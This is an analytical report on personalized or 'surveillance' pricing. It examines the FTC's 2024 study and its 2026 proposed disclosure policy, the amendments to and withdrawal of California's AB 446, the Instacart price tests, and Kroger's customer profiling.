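Machine learning is most useful at this step. An analyst could get the probabilities for two kinds of customer by counting past sales, but when there are hundreds of details about each person, a machine learning model can find which combinations predict a purchase and estimate each customer's probability of buying at each price. The ZipRecruiter experiment used a model of this kind. Machine learning can also form the customer groups. Cornerstone Research's *Personalized Pricing Antitrust and Policy Considerations in the Age of Personalization* (2025) notes that the FTC has described personalized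 pricing as processing consumer data with machine learning or AI. But a pharmacy could get a similar result from one fixed rule, such as sending a coupon to anyone who hasn't bought tablets in 60 days. FTC staff said machine learning made detailed targeting easier, but they didn't describe any vendor's model.

The pharmacy only has to compare two prices, and the table contains no estimate of the most that either customer would pay. Some vendor documents did refer to customers' "willingness to pay", or to the price bracket of their past purchases, but a tool can set different prices for different people without calculating either. A legal definition that depends on such an estimate could therefore miss some of these tools.

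Some tools recommend the price itself rather than a coupon, and can update it as often as every minute for a website or a store with electronic shelf labels. Others change the order of search results. In the staff's best-known example, an app that has identified someone as a new parent puts more expensive baby thermometers on the first page. Each thermometer could still cost everyone the same, as with Orbitz's hotels.

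The last step is to test the discount. If the pharmacy has always charged $20, it cannot tell from its records how many occasional customers would buy at $16. It could find out by sending the coupon to a random 500 of its 1,000 occasional customers. If 300 of them buy with the coupon, and only 100 of the other 500 buy at full price, the pharmacy makes a profit of $1,200 from the first group and $800 from the second, so the coupon is worth sending to all 1,000. The staff described tools that track which emails people open, which links they click and how quickly they leave the page, but did not describe any vendor running a random price test.

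Much of this technology comes from advertising. In a blog post from the same month, FTC staff noted that companies can also set prices with the methods they use to choose who sees an ad. A retailer that already targets its ads has much of the data and software it would need to target its discounts.

Retailers that buy from the same vendor may also get similar predictions, which is the danger in the 2025 model of correlated pricing algorithms. The six vendors had at least 250 clients, so many businesses must have shared a vendor. The staff did not report whether any businesses with the same vendor were direct competitors.

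### The 250 businesses and the 1 to 5 percent

The FTC's staff found that the six vendors together had at least 250 clients, which sold to "some combination of consumers and businesses". This became the study's most repeated finding. In March 2026, however, the Assembly privacy committee's staff wrote that at least 250 businesses "have adopted" technologies capable of surveillance pricing.

Those clients included grocers, clothing shops, hardware stores and online casinos, where surveillance pricing is at least possible. They also included wholesalers and makers of building supplies, which may have no individual shoppers to profile. Even a supermarket on the list might have bought software that sets one price for a whole region or only chooses which ads to show.

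The FTC's staff did not show that any of the vendors' 250 clients had charged two people different prices because of their personal data, or estimate how many had. Some may well have done so, since several of the tools seem designed for it. But the number of companies using surveillance pricing could be lower or higher than 250, because some clients may never have used it and other companies may have bought tools elsewhere or built their own.

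The revenue figure has a weaker basis. The committee's staff wrote that the FTC had found revenue increases of 1 to 5 percent at businesses that had implemented surveillance pricing, and cited page 10 of the FTC staff paper. That page reports that multiple vendors described their tools as supporting revenue growth of 2 to 5 percent, and that multiple vendors claimed margin increases of 1 to 4 percent. The committee's range seems to combine the bottom of the margin range with the top of the revenue range.

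Both ranges come from the vendors, who have a reason to make their products look good, and the FTC did not verify them with its own measurements. Some vendors reported the effect across all transactions and others reported it for an average customer, so the individual claims may not be comparable. It is also unclear whether a 4 percent increase would raise a 30 percent margin to 34 percent or to 31.2 percent.

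Even if the vendors' numbers are right, they don't show how much money came from personalized prices. Revenue can rise because a store sells more, and margins can rise because automated pricing saves on labor. A company can also gain by choosing a better single price, which accounted for most of the estimated gain in profit at ZipRecruiter.

News reports also went further than the FTC's staff had. In January 2025, The Record, a cybersecurity news site, wrote that businesses "charge customers more" based on their data, and attributed this to the FTC. In August 2026, the Associated Press described the findings as showing that grocers, clothing companies and others use outside firms to individualize online prices (Durbin, 2026, *FTC proposal would require retailers to be transparent about personalized pricing*). The agency's leadership deserves some of the blame. When the findings came out,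 Lina Khan, then the FTC's chair, said that retailers "frequently use" personal information to set tailored prices. Her staff had mostly written about what the tools could do, and had no estimate of how often anyone used them that way.

The study is still useful because it showed that established companies were selling software for targeting prices and promotions, that their clients included retailers, and that the software could use data as detailed as mouse movements. Earlier investigations could not have shown this because they were done from outside the companies.

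### The objections and the missing report

The commission voted 3 to 2 to let the staff publish, according to the FTC's announcement. The two Republicans, Andrew Ferguson and Melissa Holyoak, voted no. Both had supported opening the study six months earlier.

*Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson* (2025), which Holyoak joined, accused the Democratic majority of rushing to meet a "nakedly political deadline" before Donald Trump took office. Ferguson argued that the commission should finish its work and publish one full report. He warned that releasing first impressions and hypothetical examples could damage trust in 6(b) studies, and that companies might cooperate less if they feared the agency would publish harmful information before hearing them out.

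He was right that the staff's examples were hypothetical. *Will This Be on the Exam?* (2025), by the law firm BCLP, which had no vote in the matter, also noted that the staff discussed "solely hypothetical use cases". It described a companion paper, which the FTC called an issue spotlight, as a roundup of past articles. The argument for waiting is harder to assess, because it depends on whether the full report eventually appears.

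Ferguson became chair three days after the release. The FTC had invited public comments on surveillance pricing until 17 April 2025, but he closed the comment period within his first week, as Retail Brew reported in *New FTC chair shuts down public comment on retailers' surveillance pricing* (2025). The agency ended four other requests for comment from the last days of the Biden administration at the same time. Alvaro Bedoya, a Democratic commissioner, accused Ferguson of shutting out the American people, according to Bloomberg Law's *FTC Pulls Five Biden-Era Actions From Public Comment* (2025).

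The study continued after the comments closed. An FTC lawyer said in 2025 that a fuller report would hopefully come out by the end of the year, according to MLex's *US FTC's surveillance pricing study remains ongoing, agency lawyer says*. No report had appeared by 15 April 2026, when Senator Maria Cantwell asked Ferguson for a date. He said he didn't know, according to Lima-Strong's *Transcript* (2026). By then the commission had only two members, both Republicans, because Trump had fired the Democrats and Holyoak had left.

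According to Hughes (2026), in *Personalized pricing a 'top priority,' US FTC commissioners tell Congress*, Ferguson told the senators that he took the issue seriously. He pointed to an investigation of Instacart's price tests and said he had asked staff to explore a policy on disclosure. He also said the agency was looking into whether personalized pricing was happening. This was almost 21 months after the FTC had ordered eight companies to explain their pricing tools.

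### The 2026 policy

On 19 August 2026, the two commissioners voted unanimously to seek comment on the *Federal Trade Commission's Proposed Enforcement Policy Statement Regarding Personalized Pricing* (2026). They wrote that Congress had not given them the power to ban personalized pricing in all circumstances. But they also wrote that where shoppers reasonably expect everyone to see the same price, a business that personalizes it should clearly disclose that fact, the basis for the price and the types of data it used. In their view, a business that doesn't is likely breaking Section 5 of the FTC Act, which prohibits unfair or deceptive practices.

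Ferguson had already used the title's term, "personalized pricing", in his 2025 dissent. The statement goes beyond the willingness-to-pay test in the FTC's press release by also covering prices that depend on whether a consumer seems likely to compare prices elsewhere.

The legal argument has two parts, deception and unfairness. A practice is deceptive if it is likely to mislead a reasonable consumer about something that matters to their decision. Hiding that a price is personalized can matter a great deal, because a shopper who doesn't know can't respond by using a private browser window or going to another shop. A practice is unfair if it causes substantial harm that consumers cannot reasonably avoid and that its benefits do not outweigh. The commissioners reasoned that paying a higher price may be a substantial harm, that secrecy can make it unavoidable, and that any benefits of personalized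 pricing may be possible without secrecy. The last point lets them accept that personalized prices help some shoppers while still objecting to hidden ones.

The disclosure has to be specific. Telling a shopper that her price is "specially selected" would probably mislead her. A retailer would likely meet the requirement by saying, accurately and prominently, that the price reflects what it thinks she will pay, based on her past purchases through the same account. The commissioners took no position on whether some personal prices might be unfair even with full disclosure. They accepted that prices for insurance and credit necessarily depend on the customer.

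The statement gives seven examples of pricing that would raise concerns without adequate disclosure. In one, a grocery chain charges more for milk because its data shows several children in the household. In another, a ride-hailing company charges more because the rider doesn't have a competitor's app on her phone. In a third, which closely resembles the Target case, a retailer raises a price on its website when the shopper is in its store or parking lot.

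In all seven, the company charges someone more, so the pharmacy's position is unclear. Its regular customers pay the ordinary $20, and the only personal price is the $16 that other people get. The statement warns against presenting a higher price as a discount, but it doesn't address whether a store must tell loyal customers that it withheld a real discount from them.

The law firm Holland & Knight (2026) called the proposal the culmination of several years of FTC work, including the 2024 study, but the proposal seems to draw little on that study. Its footnotes cite Ferguson's statement from the day the study began, but not the staff's findings. The commissioners wrote that the extent of personalized pricing "is not well understood" and that its effects on consumers are unclear.

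The policy would not be binding, and the FTC would still have to prove in each case that the company had broken an existing law. *Fine Print for Every Price* (2026), published on the law and economics blog Truth on the Market, criticized the proposal but considered this limited approach an improvement on the agency's earlier step toward a binding rule.

The FTC extended the comment deadline to 25 September, according to DLA Piper's *FTC seeks comment on proposed enforcement policy statement regarding personalized pricing* (2026). Truth in Advertising, one of several consumer groups that wanted more than disclosure, called disclosure a start in *With Personalized Pricing, Disclosure Is a Start, But Not a Finish Line* (2026). NetChoice, a technology trade group, asked the agency to withdraw the statement, saying it lacked evidence of "a widespread problem", as MediaPost's *NetChoice To FTC*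 (2026) reported. The FTC had just conceded that it did not know how common the practice was, so it was poorly placed to rebut that claim.

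## California's first bill, AB 446, in 2025

Ward introduced AB 446 on 6 February 2025, about three weeks after the FTC's staff published their findings. It would have banned surveillance pricing by any seller of any good or service. By the end of August, it applied only to large grocery stores that used surveillance pricing to raise prices. Ward decided that he would rather pass no bill that year than pass the narrower version.

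CalMatters' *AB 446* (2025) reproduces the five versions of the text, which changed as follows:

| Date of text | Businesses covered | Prices covered | Data covered | Who could sue for penalties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 February | All | Any price based on the data | Personal, aggregate and deidentified | Private plaintiffs |
| 20 March | All but insurers | Any that differed from a "standard price" | Personal and aggregate | Private plaintiffs |
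| 1 May | All but insurers | Customized prices | Personal and aggregate | Private plaintiffs |
| 17 July | All but insurers | Customized prices | Personal | Public prosecutors |
| 29 August | Large grocery stores | Customized price increases | Personal | Public prosecutors |

### A ban without exceptions

In California, a bill's sponsors are the outside groups that promote it. AB 446's sponsors, according to the committees' analyses, were Consumer Watchdog and the Western States Council of the United Food and Commercial Workers (UFCW), a union that represents grocery workers. Consumer Watchdog later named Consumer Reports as a third.

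The union feared that supermarkets could use facial recognition and electronic shelf labels to recognize a shopper and change the price in front of her. The grocery chain Kroger planned to use electronic shelf labels and, according to an October 2024 news report, was exploring facial recognition in its stores. Neither sponsor showed that a store had changed prices this way. The union also argued that companies with the most data would gain a permanent advantage over smaller rivals. Rhodes and Zhou's result for markets where only some firms can personalize prices gives that concern some support.

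The February text was short and broad. It banned any price based even partly on personal information gathered through "electronic surveillance technology", a term that seems wide enough to include browser cookies and loyalty cards. It had no exemptions, even for price differences that reflected differences in cost. Unlike the CCPA, it also counted as personal information both deidentified data, such as one shopper's purchases with everything that could identify her removed, and aggregate data, such as the number of egg cartons a store sold in a month.

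Under the bill, a shopper could sue for a penalty on each item sold, up to the limit for an individual's claim in small claims court. If the seller broke the law intentionally, the penalty could triple, and the seller would also lose its revenue from the violation. The losing side, whether shopper or seller, would pay the winner's legal fees.

The bill opened with a list of factual findings. At least one of them, that Orbitz had charged Mac users more, was wrong. The California Chamber of Commerce (CalChamber) complained that the findings seemed incorrect or out of date, and Ward removed them in March.

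CalChamber also disputed the San Francisco hotel example, arguing that Californians saw higher prices because state law requires booking sites to include all fees in the price they show. *Surveillance pricing* (2025), the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis for the first hearing, replied that fees alone could not explain a gap of $511 a night. It quoted a spokesperson for the travel site Booking, who said hotels could set special rates by country or for mobile users, and that these were discounts rather than higher prices. The spokesperson thus accepted that prices can depend on the customer's location and disputed only which price is the normal one. That question later caused trouble for the bill.

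### Two rewrites in the Assembly

The privacy committee passed the bill 10 to 3 on 18 March, with amendments. Its staff thought the original ban was too broad. For example, a plumber might use a customer's address to charge more for a house on a remote hill because it takes longer to reach. Ward agreed to exempt price differences based solely on cost, as well as insurers, who use personal data to assess risk.

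He also agreed to remove deidentified data but kept aggregate data. The staff reasoned that a seller could use aggregate data to guess that a group of customers could afford to pay more, even if some of them couldn't.

The March text compared each price with a "standard price", which the seller had to set for all consumers without using personal or aggregate data. So a supermarket that set its ordinary egg price by looking at last year's total sales would have had no standard price. The text also allowed a discount only if the seller offered it "to all consumers on equal terms", which, read strictly, would have ruled out a discount for seniors.

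On 1 May, Ward removed the standard price from the bill and defined surveillance pricing as setting a "customized price" for a specific consumer or group. He added exemptions for publicly disclosed offers, discounts for broad groups such as students, and loyalty programs that customers choose to join. To qualify, a seller had to disclose the terms before collecting any data and give the discount to everyone who met them. The seller could not reuse the data for profiling, targeted advertising or individual prices.

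The California Assembly Judiciary Committee's *Surveillance pricing* (2025) gives examples of what the bill would allow. A furniture store could charge $75 to deliver a couch to the Sierra foothills and $25 to central Sacramento, if the costs differed. A skincare company could offer half off to people who had recently left its mailing list, as long as it disclosed the reason and offered the discount to everyone in that situation. But a store could not change a price because a customer's phone showed that she was near a competitor.

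Under these rules, the pharmacy in the earlier example could probably have kept its $4 coupon by announcing that anyone who hadn't bought allergy tablets in 60 days would get one. A coupon based on a machine learning score would have been much harder to offer, because the pharmacy would have had to tell customers in advance how to qualify.

The May text also made lawsuits riskier for businesses. The maximum penalty became $12,500 per violation, with each consumer or transaction counting as a separate violation, so an illegal coupon sent to 1,000 customers could in theory cost a business $12.5 million. Winning plaintiffs could still recover their legal fees, but the text removed that right for businesses that won.

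A coalition led by CalChamber objected that the bill treated every price difference, including a discount, as illegal until the company proved that an exemption applied. It also objected that the bill didn't define "customized". A chain might charge different prices for the same tomatoes at different stores because of local demand as well as transport costs, and the coalition feared that the chain would have to defend this in court. Ward and the sponsors answered that the bill didn't prohibit dynamic pricing. They were probably right, since everyone in a given store would pay the same for the tomatoes, but a definition would have made this clear.

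The Judiciary Committee passed the bill 8 to 3 on 6 May. At the hearing, Ward cited the FTC staff's figure, which came from the companies selling the tools, of 2 to 5 percent more revenue. CalChamber's lobbyist, Robert Moutrie, told the committee that his group didn't oppose a ban on using data to raise prices, according to Privacy Daily's *California Assembly Committee Advances Surveillance Pricing Bill* (2025). He objected that companies would have to go to court to defend discounts.

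The coalition had offered amendments along those lines, but Ward had not accepted them by the time the Assembly voted, according to CalChamber's *Cost Driver Creating New Reasons to Sue for Consumer-Friendly Pricing Passes Assembly* (2025). "Cost Driver" is the group's label for bills it expects to raise costs. The Assembly passed AB 446 on 12 May by 47 to 20, with 12 members not voting. AB 2564 received five fewer votes a year later.

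### Concessions in the Senate

The California Senate Judiciary Committee passed the bill 10 to 2 on 15 July, after Ward agreed to remove aggregate data from the bill and to let only public prosecutors seek penalties. The committee's *Surveillance pricing* (2025) describes the objections behind both changes.

The industry coalition illustrated its objection about aggregate data with a supermarket that has too much pumpkin pie mix and checks how much it sold the previous October before deciding whether to hold a sale. The coalition said AB 446 would forbid this unless every customer from that month had consented. The objection fit the March text better than the May one, because a sale open to every shopper is hardly a customized price. Ward's concession on this point weakened the bill only slightly, because a seller that wants to charge one shopper more than another usually needs some information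 about that shopper, and the bill still covered prices based only partly on personal information.

Dropping consumers' right to sue for penalties was a larger concession. The coalition had warned that businesses would cancel even legal discounts to avoid lawsuits and "shakedown demand letters". Under the new text, consumers could still sue for a court order to stop the practice, and recover legal fees if they won, but they could not collect penalties. Only the attorney general, district attorneys and some city and county lawyers could seek penalties, if they had time to investigate.

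Ward also added an exemption for discounts that customers get by knowingly providing specific information. The seller could not combine that information with data from elsewhere. For example, a store could offer a discount to customers who gave their birthdays, but it couldn't buy their browsing histories to set the amount.

### Only groceries, and only increases

The Senate Appropriations Committee put the bill on its suspense file on 18 August and released it on 29 August by 4 votes to 2. The committee made two major changes, listed in its *Surveillance pricing* (2025). The ban would apply only to a "grocery establishment", and surveillance pricing would be defined as a customized price *increase*.

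The committee's published cost estimates do not explain these changes. The state Department of Justice expected to spend about $1 million or less on enforcement, including two lawyers, an investigator and two other staff. The committee published that figure before narrowing the bill and repeated it afterward. The committee gave no reason for choosing groceries. The National Law Review attributed the choice to shoppers' ability to put off buying electronics but not food.

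Lobbying is a more likely explanation for the change than cost. The opponents listed that week included associations of airlines, hotels, car dealers, bankers and theme parks, and the amended bill no longer applied to any of those industries. The Legislature's appropriations committees also narrowed two related bills that day, SB 295 and AB 325, on pricing algorithms that use competitors' data (Bloomberg Government, *Curbs on Algorithmic Pricing Advanced by California Lawmakers*, 2025). Another bill that year, SB 259, would have barred online prices based on data such as a device's location or the software installed on it.

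The committee took its definition of a grocery establishment from a labor law about workers at stores that change owners. According to FindLaw (2025), the definition covers stores of more than 15,000 square feet that sell mainly food to take home. It excluded small food shops and all the early cases that supporters had used to argue for a ban. Orbitz, the Princeton Review, hotels and ride-hailing apps do not sell groceries, and Target probably didn't qualify because food isn't its main business.

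Limiting the ban to price increases weakened it even for supermarkets, because the bill didn't specify the starting price for measuring an increase. A store could have inflated its shelf prices and sent customers coupons of different sizes, as in the earlier egg example, then argued that it hadn't increased anyone's price.

The California Legislature's *Surveillance pricing* (2025), the bill text of 29 August, also deletes the rule against combining a customer's information with data from elsewhere and the ban on reusing discount data for profiling and advertising. These deletions are not on the committee's list, unless the committee counted them among its "conforming changes". Without these rules, a supermarket could have used its loyalty program to build the kind of profiles that the bill's supporters feared.

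CalChamber removed the bill from its list of Cost Drivers but still opposed it, even though the ban now covered only price increases. CalChamber's *Amendments Narrow Coverage of Cost Driver; Author Delays Action Until January* describes a letter of 3 September in which a coalition argued that the bill contradicted itself on discounts. According to the coalition, the definition covered only increases, which suggested that stores could offer any discount, but the bill still contained the May conditions on discounts. The coalition warned that grocers might drop some offers because they could not predict how a court would resolve the contradiction.

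The coalition's objection had merit. In July, Senate staff had described the discount provisions as "exceptions" to the ban, but the California Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *Surveillance pricing* (2025), written on 2 September, called them "limitations" on discounts. Deleting the conditions would have been the simplest fix, but the bill would then have put almost no limits on personal coupons.

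### Ward's withdrawal

Ward announced on 4 September that he was holding the bill until 2026. In *Assemblymember Ward’s “Surveillance Pricing” Bill (AB 446) to become a Two Year Bill*, Ward (2025) blamed "misinformation from the opposition" and the Appropriations Committee's amendments. He wrote that Californians deserved real protections, "not watered-down half measures".

Consumer Watchdog agreed with him. In its *Industry Disinformation Kills Surveillance Pricing Bill*, privacy advocate Justin Kloczko said the amended bill was "not ready for primetime", and the group complained that the committee had "gutted" it out of public view. The group also accused industry groups of running advertisements and opinion pieces that ignored the bill's exemptions for loyalty programs and group discounts. Those exemptions had been in the text since May, so a claim that AB 446 banned all such discounts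 was false. But the exemptions came with conditions, so opponents could fairly say that some existing offers would have to change.

Ward could have tried to pass the grocery version and expand it later. But he still needed to win a vote in each house, and the bill's strongest supporters were unenthusiastic about the text. A law that supermarkets could avoid with coupons might also have made it easier for legislators to treat the problem as solved. However, the law would have given prosecutors some power over open surcharges at large grocery stores, and by waiting, he risked getting no law at all.

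The bill went to the Senate's inactive file on 10 September at Senator Jerry McNerney's request, and LegiScan's *Surveillance pricing* (2025) records no action after that. Ward could have revived it in January 2026, but he introduced a new bill, AB 2564, in February instead. *Assemblymember Ward Reintroduces Legislation to Ban Surveillance Pricing* (Office of Assemblymember Chris Ward, 2026) presents AB 2564 as building on AB 446.

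## The Instacart price tests and the California investigation, 2025 to 2026

In September 2025, the month Ward set AB 446 aside, Consumer Reports, the progressive think tank Groundwork Collaborative and the nonprofit news organization More Perfect Union compared the prices shoppers saw on Instacart, an app for ordering groceries from chains such as Safeway and Costco. Shoppers often saw different prices for the same item in the same store at the same time. The sponsors of AB 2564 later cited these tests, which did not show that the differences depended on anyone's personal data.

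### How the tests worked

Groundwork Collaborative's *Same Cart Different Price* (2025), published on 9 December, covers tests at five stores in four cities: a Safeway in Seattle, two Safeways in Washington, D.C., and Targets in Saint Paul, Minnesota, and North Canton, Ohio. In four of the tests, volunteers joined an hour-long video call, where researchers told them which store to select and helped them add the same 18 to 20 products to their Instacart carts. The volunteers then took screenshots of the prices and answered questions about themselves, without buying anything. They chose store pickup or, at Target, delivery to the store's own address, so that delivery distance could not affect the prices. In the fifth test, volunteers did the same together in a conference room about a mile from one of the Washington Safeways.

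Of the 437 people who took part, only 193 sent submissions the researchers could use. Many of the other submissions lacked a screenshot of an item or showed the wrong package size or store. Those mistakes are unlikely to have depended on the prices, so leaving them out probably didn't distort the results. But it left an average of only about 45 shoppers for each video test and 14 for the one in the conference room. Consumer Reports recruited many of the volunteers from its own members, and Groundwork Collaborative acknowledges that they don't represent the U.S. population.

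Shoppers saw more than one price for 74 percent of the products in the tests. For those products, the highest price was on average 13 percent above the lowest, and the widest gap was 23 percent. At one of the Washington Safeways, a dozen Lucerne eggs cost $3.99, $4.28, $4.59, $4.69 or $4.79, depending on the shopper, so the highest price was 20 percent above the lowest. The price of a box of ten Clif energy bars in Seattle varied by $2.56.

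Whole baskets varied less than single items, because someone with a high price for one product often had a lower price for another. These are the lowest and highest basket totals that Groundwork Collaborative listed for each store:

| Store | Lowest total | Highest total | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safeway, Seattle | $114.34 | $123.93 | 8.4% |
| Target, North Canton | $84.43 | $90.47 | 7.2% |
| Target, Saint Paul | $81.24 | $86.78 | 6.8% |
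| Safeway, Washington | $105.08 | $109.80 | 4.5% |
| Another Safeway, Washington | $116.40 | $121.60 | 4.5% |

Groundwork Collaborative reported an average gap of about 7 percent. The simple average of these five is a little over 6 percent, so Groundwork may have given more weight to the tests with more shoppers.

Some shoppers saw the same price but different discounts. Everyone at a Washington Safeway could buy a bottle of Heinz ketchup for $4.99, but the crossed-out "original" price was $5.29 for some and as much as $5.59 for others. A higher original price could make an ordinary price look like a bargain. Groundwork Collaborative suggested that the practice might conflict with the FTC's guidance against fictitious original prices.

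### The $1,200 estimate

The study's most quoted figure is that Instacart's price tests could cost a household of four about $1,200 a year. The researchers used Instacart's estimate that such a household spends $363 per person per month on groceries, or $17,424 a year. Seven percent of that is $1,220, which they rounded down.

The 7 percent is the gap between the lowest and highest basket totals, so the $1,200 is the difference between a household that gets the highest total on every order and one that always gets the lowest. Both households would also have to buy all their groceries through Instacart, from stores where tests are running all year. Groundwork Collaborative accurately called the result a "cost swing" in one place, but in another wrongly described it as an extra $1,200 that a household would spend.

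A household placed in a different group at random each week would pay something in between. If the totals were evenly spread, it would pay about $600 a year more than a household that always got the lowest price. Nobody knows whether people moved between groups, because each volunteer checked the prices only once. It is also unclear what shoppers would have paid without the tests. The lowest price might have been the normal one, in which case the tests made groceries more expensive, or it might have been a temporary discount.

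### What Eversight did

In 2022, Instacart bought Eversight, which made price-testing software. Retailers could use the software to run price tests on Instacart from 2023, according to FOX 7 Austin's *Instacart ending price test program after backlash*. It slightly changed the prices of a few products for each shopper and tracked what people bought. It varied many prices at once in balanced combinations, so that a retailer could work out the effect of each price separately. Instacart assured retailers on its website that "end shoppers are not aware that they're in an experiment", as Groundwork Collaborative noted.

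For example, suppose the eggs cost the store $3.50, and the software shows 100 shoppers a price of $3.99 and another 100 a price of $4.79. If 60 people in the first group buy them, the store makes $29.40. If 50 people in the second group buy them, it makes $64.50. The store's cost and the numbers of buyers are invented. The store then has a good reason to charge everyone $4.79. If it does, all its customers will pay the same higher price after the test, even though the store has used no personal data.

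A test can also lead to price cuts, if enough people buy more when a product is cheaper. Instacart stressed this, saying the results helped retailers decide where to lower prices for everyone. It also advertised that Eversight could raise a grocery store's sales by 1 to 3 percent and the profit from each additional sale by 2 to 5 percent. Like similar numbers in the FTC staff's paper, these come from the company selling the software.

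Random price tests can also be a first step toward personalized prices, as they were at ZipRecruiter. To set prices this way, Instacart would have needed to link its test results to shoppers' profiles.

### Chance or personal data

To check whether shoppers' characteristics could explain the prices, the researchers compared average prices between groups of volunteers by age, race, gender, income and how often they used Instacart. They also ran regressions, which estimate the effect of each characteristic while holding the others constant. The differences were small and not statistically significant. Location doesn't seem to explain the prices either, since people in the same conference room saw different prices.

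This evidence for random assignment is weaker than it looks. With so few shoppers in each test, the researchers could easily have missed a small effect. They didn't collect shopping history in any of the Safeway tests, even though past purchases are among the most useful data for setting personal prices. Some volunteers also opened an Instacart account just for the test, so the company would have had little data of its own for personalizing their prices.

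At the Saint Paul Target, almost every shopper belonged to one of seven groups, and everyone in a group saw the same price for every item in the basket. Two of the investigators, Gardner and Gedye, called the range of prices "systematic discrimination" in *Same Cart Different Price* (2026), their slides for a United Nations working group. The grouping suggests that the software assigned shoppers to groups instead of drawing each item's price separately, because separate draws would almost never give two people the same price for every item. But the groups would look the same whether the software assigned shoppers by chance or by profile.

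Gardner and Gedye also pointed to patents held by Instacart and Eversight that mention purchase history, age, gender, household size and income, and describe sorting customers into "subpopulations". Instacart replied that patents use overly broad language to keep a company's options open. This explanation is believable, since companies often patent things they never do. The patents show only that someone had thought of using this data.

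Instacart's account of its discounts is better evidence than its price tests that personal data affected what some people paid. The company told the researchers that the tests used no personal or demographic data, but that food brands advertising on Instacart "may use behavioral data" for discounts and promotions. Groundwork Collaborative found that Instacart also offered retailers and brands ways to target offers at new customers or people living near a competing store. So two people might have seen different egg prices by chance and then received different coupons because of their data.

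The study is therefore good evidence of random price tests but weak evidence of surveillance pricing in the ordinary sense. James (2026) likewise wrote in Newsweek's *Full list of companies FTC probing over "personalized pricing"* that the study did not establish that personal data caused the price differences. The distinction would have mattered less under AB 2564, which also covered random variations in online prices.

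Many shoppers don't seem to care much about the distinction. James reports that in a September 2025 survey of 2,240 adults, 72 percent of those who had used Instacart in the past year said they didn't want it to charge users different prices for any reason.

### The companies' replies and the end of the tests

Instacart called the tests limited and short-term. It said only 10 retail partners took part, all of which already charged more on Instacart than in their stores. Gardner and Gedye replied that those partners make up a large share of the U.S. grocery market. In November 2025, the investigators had 88 volunteers check two products at 15 retailers and found similar price differences at Albertsons, Costco, Kroger and Sprouts.

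Instacart also said that most customers saw the standard price. Gardner and Gedye replied that 92 percent had paid more than the lowest price, but that figure comes from the Seattle Safeway alone. In North Canton, nearly 63 percent of shoppers saw one of the two lowest totals, which were 38 cents apart. The 92 percent figure also doesn't contradict Instacart's claim, because the standard price need not be the lowest. At the Seattle Safeway, a box of Wheat Thins cost $4.89 for 62 percent of shoppers and less for everyone else. If $4.89 was the standard price, most shoppers saw it, as Instacart said, and the others got a discount. The investigators compared shoppers with each other, so their results can't show which price was standard.

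Instacart's claim that retailers controlled their own prices was wrong in at least one case. Target told the investigators that it had no business relationship with Instacart and did not set Instacart's prices. Instacart then acknowledged that it copied Target's public prices and added a markup to cover its own costs. It had been testing the size of that markup at the two Target stores, and said those tests were over. Albertsons (which owns Safeway), Costco and Kroger did not respond to questions about the tests, and Sprouts declined to comment.

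On 22 December, 13 days after the study came out, Instacart ended all item price tests. It promised that two families shopping for the same items at the same store and the same time would see the same prices. It still said the tests had never used personal data or individual shopping behavior, but conceded that they had left some people "questioning the prices they see". The Associated Press reported in Fortune's *Instacart ends a program that tested how much shoppers would pay* (2025) that the company had compared the tests to stores charging different prices in different places.

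Instacart's promise to stop price tests covered item prices but not discounts. Retailers and food brands could keep testing different promotions on different customers, which Instacart called standard practice, according to Consumer Reports' *Instacart Stops Pricing Tests on Its Platform Amid Outrage From Customers*. Shoppers could therefore still pay different amounts for the same product.

The investigators also asked about Carrot Tags, Instacart's electronic shelf labels, which let a store change prices remotely. An Instacart patent describes using similar labels to test prices in physical stores. Gardner and Gedye wrote that Instacart said the labels were "not currently integrated" with price testing, and that the company deleted some language from its website soon after they asked. None of the five stores had electronic labels during the tests, so the study could not show whether stores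 use them to charge people different prices, as the grocery workers' union feared.

### Federal and New York inquiries

Reuters reported on 17 December that the FTC was investigating Instacart's pricing software. The agency would not confirm or deny the investigation, but told Consumer Reports that it was "disturbed" by what it had read about the company. At least 12 members of Congress wrote to Instacart or the FTC within two weeks of the study, and some introduced or promoted bills.

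The next day, Instacart agreed to refund $60 million to customers to settle an FTC case unrelated to the price tests. The FTC had accused Instacart of advertising free delivery and then charging people to have their groceries delivered. It had also accused the company of failing to tell people who signed up for a free trial that they would be automatically enrolled in a paid subscription.

In January 2026, New York's attorney general, Letitia James, asked Instacart for information about its agreements with 14 retailers and brands. Her office was concerned about how the company was complying with a new state law on disclosing the use of personal data in pricing. She complained that customers could reach Instacart's disclosure only by clicking on fine print.

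Ferguson confirmed the FTC investigation to senators that April, but no outcome had become public by early December. When the investigation began, Retail Insight Network noted that many such investigations end without enforcement action.

On 28 October 2026, the FTC announced another study under section 6(b), this time ordering information from nine companies that deal directly with consumers: Instacart, Target, Walmart, DoorDash, Uber, Lyft, Delta, United and JetBlue. The agency wants to know whether their prices vary from person to person because of loyalty programs or the analysis of personal data by "superintelligence algorithms" (quoted in Smalley, 2026, *FTC to probe major companies over personalized pricing and pay*). "Superintelligence" is the Trump administration's term for AI. The orders also cover how the ride-hailing and delivery companies set gig workers' pay.

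This study is better suited than the 2024 study to finding out whether Instacart personalized its prices, because the nine companies must document the data, tools and procedures behind their prices. Each company has 45 days to answer, so the first answers are due around 12 December.

Law360's *Tech Prices, Driver Networks Hang Over DoorDash Tie-Up* reports that DoorDash plans to buy Instacart for about $17 billion and that antitrust observers expect regulators to examine the deal closely, partly because of the pricing study. The deal may close before the FTC publishes anything.

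### Kroger's shopper profiles

In May 2025, four months before the Instacart tests, Consumer Reports published an investigation of what the supermarket chain Kroger knows about its customers. It found that Kroger has data on about 63 million customers and that more than 95 percent of transactions involve a loyalty card. Kroger's in-house data company, 84.51°, analyzes this data and uses it to create personalized discounts.

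Kroger's customer profiles also include estimates of a shopper's income and willingness to buy expensive brands, according to The Record. Kroger marketed its data to more than 50 other companies.

The guesses can be badly wrong. Kravitz, who wrote the Consumer Reports article, described Kroger's file on Hazem Salem, an Oregon man who lives a few blocks from a Kroger-owned store. Almost everything in it was wrong. One of the few things Kroger got right was that Salem was not a loyal customer. He shopped at the store only occasionally, for things like oat milk and ice cream that he couldn't find elsewhere.

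That may have been enough to set discounts. The pharmacy in the earlier example only needed to know who shopped there regularly. Mistakes about income matter more if the store uses income to decide who gets its best offers. ConsumerAffairs' *Kroger uses 'income predictor' to shape pricing, investigation finds* describes Kroger as doing this and warns that errors could keep low-income shoppers from getting the best prices.

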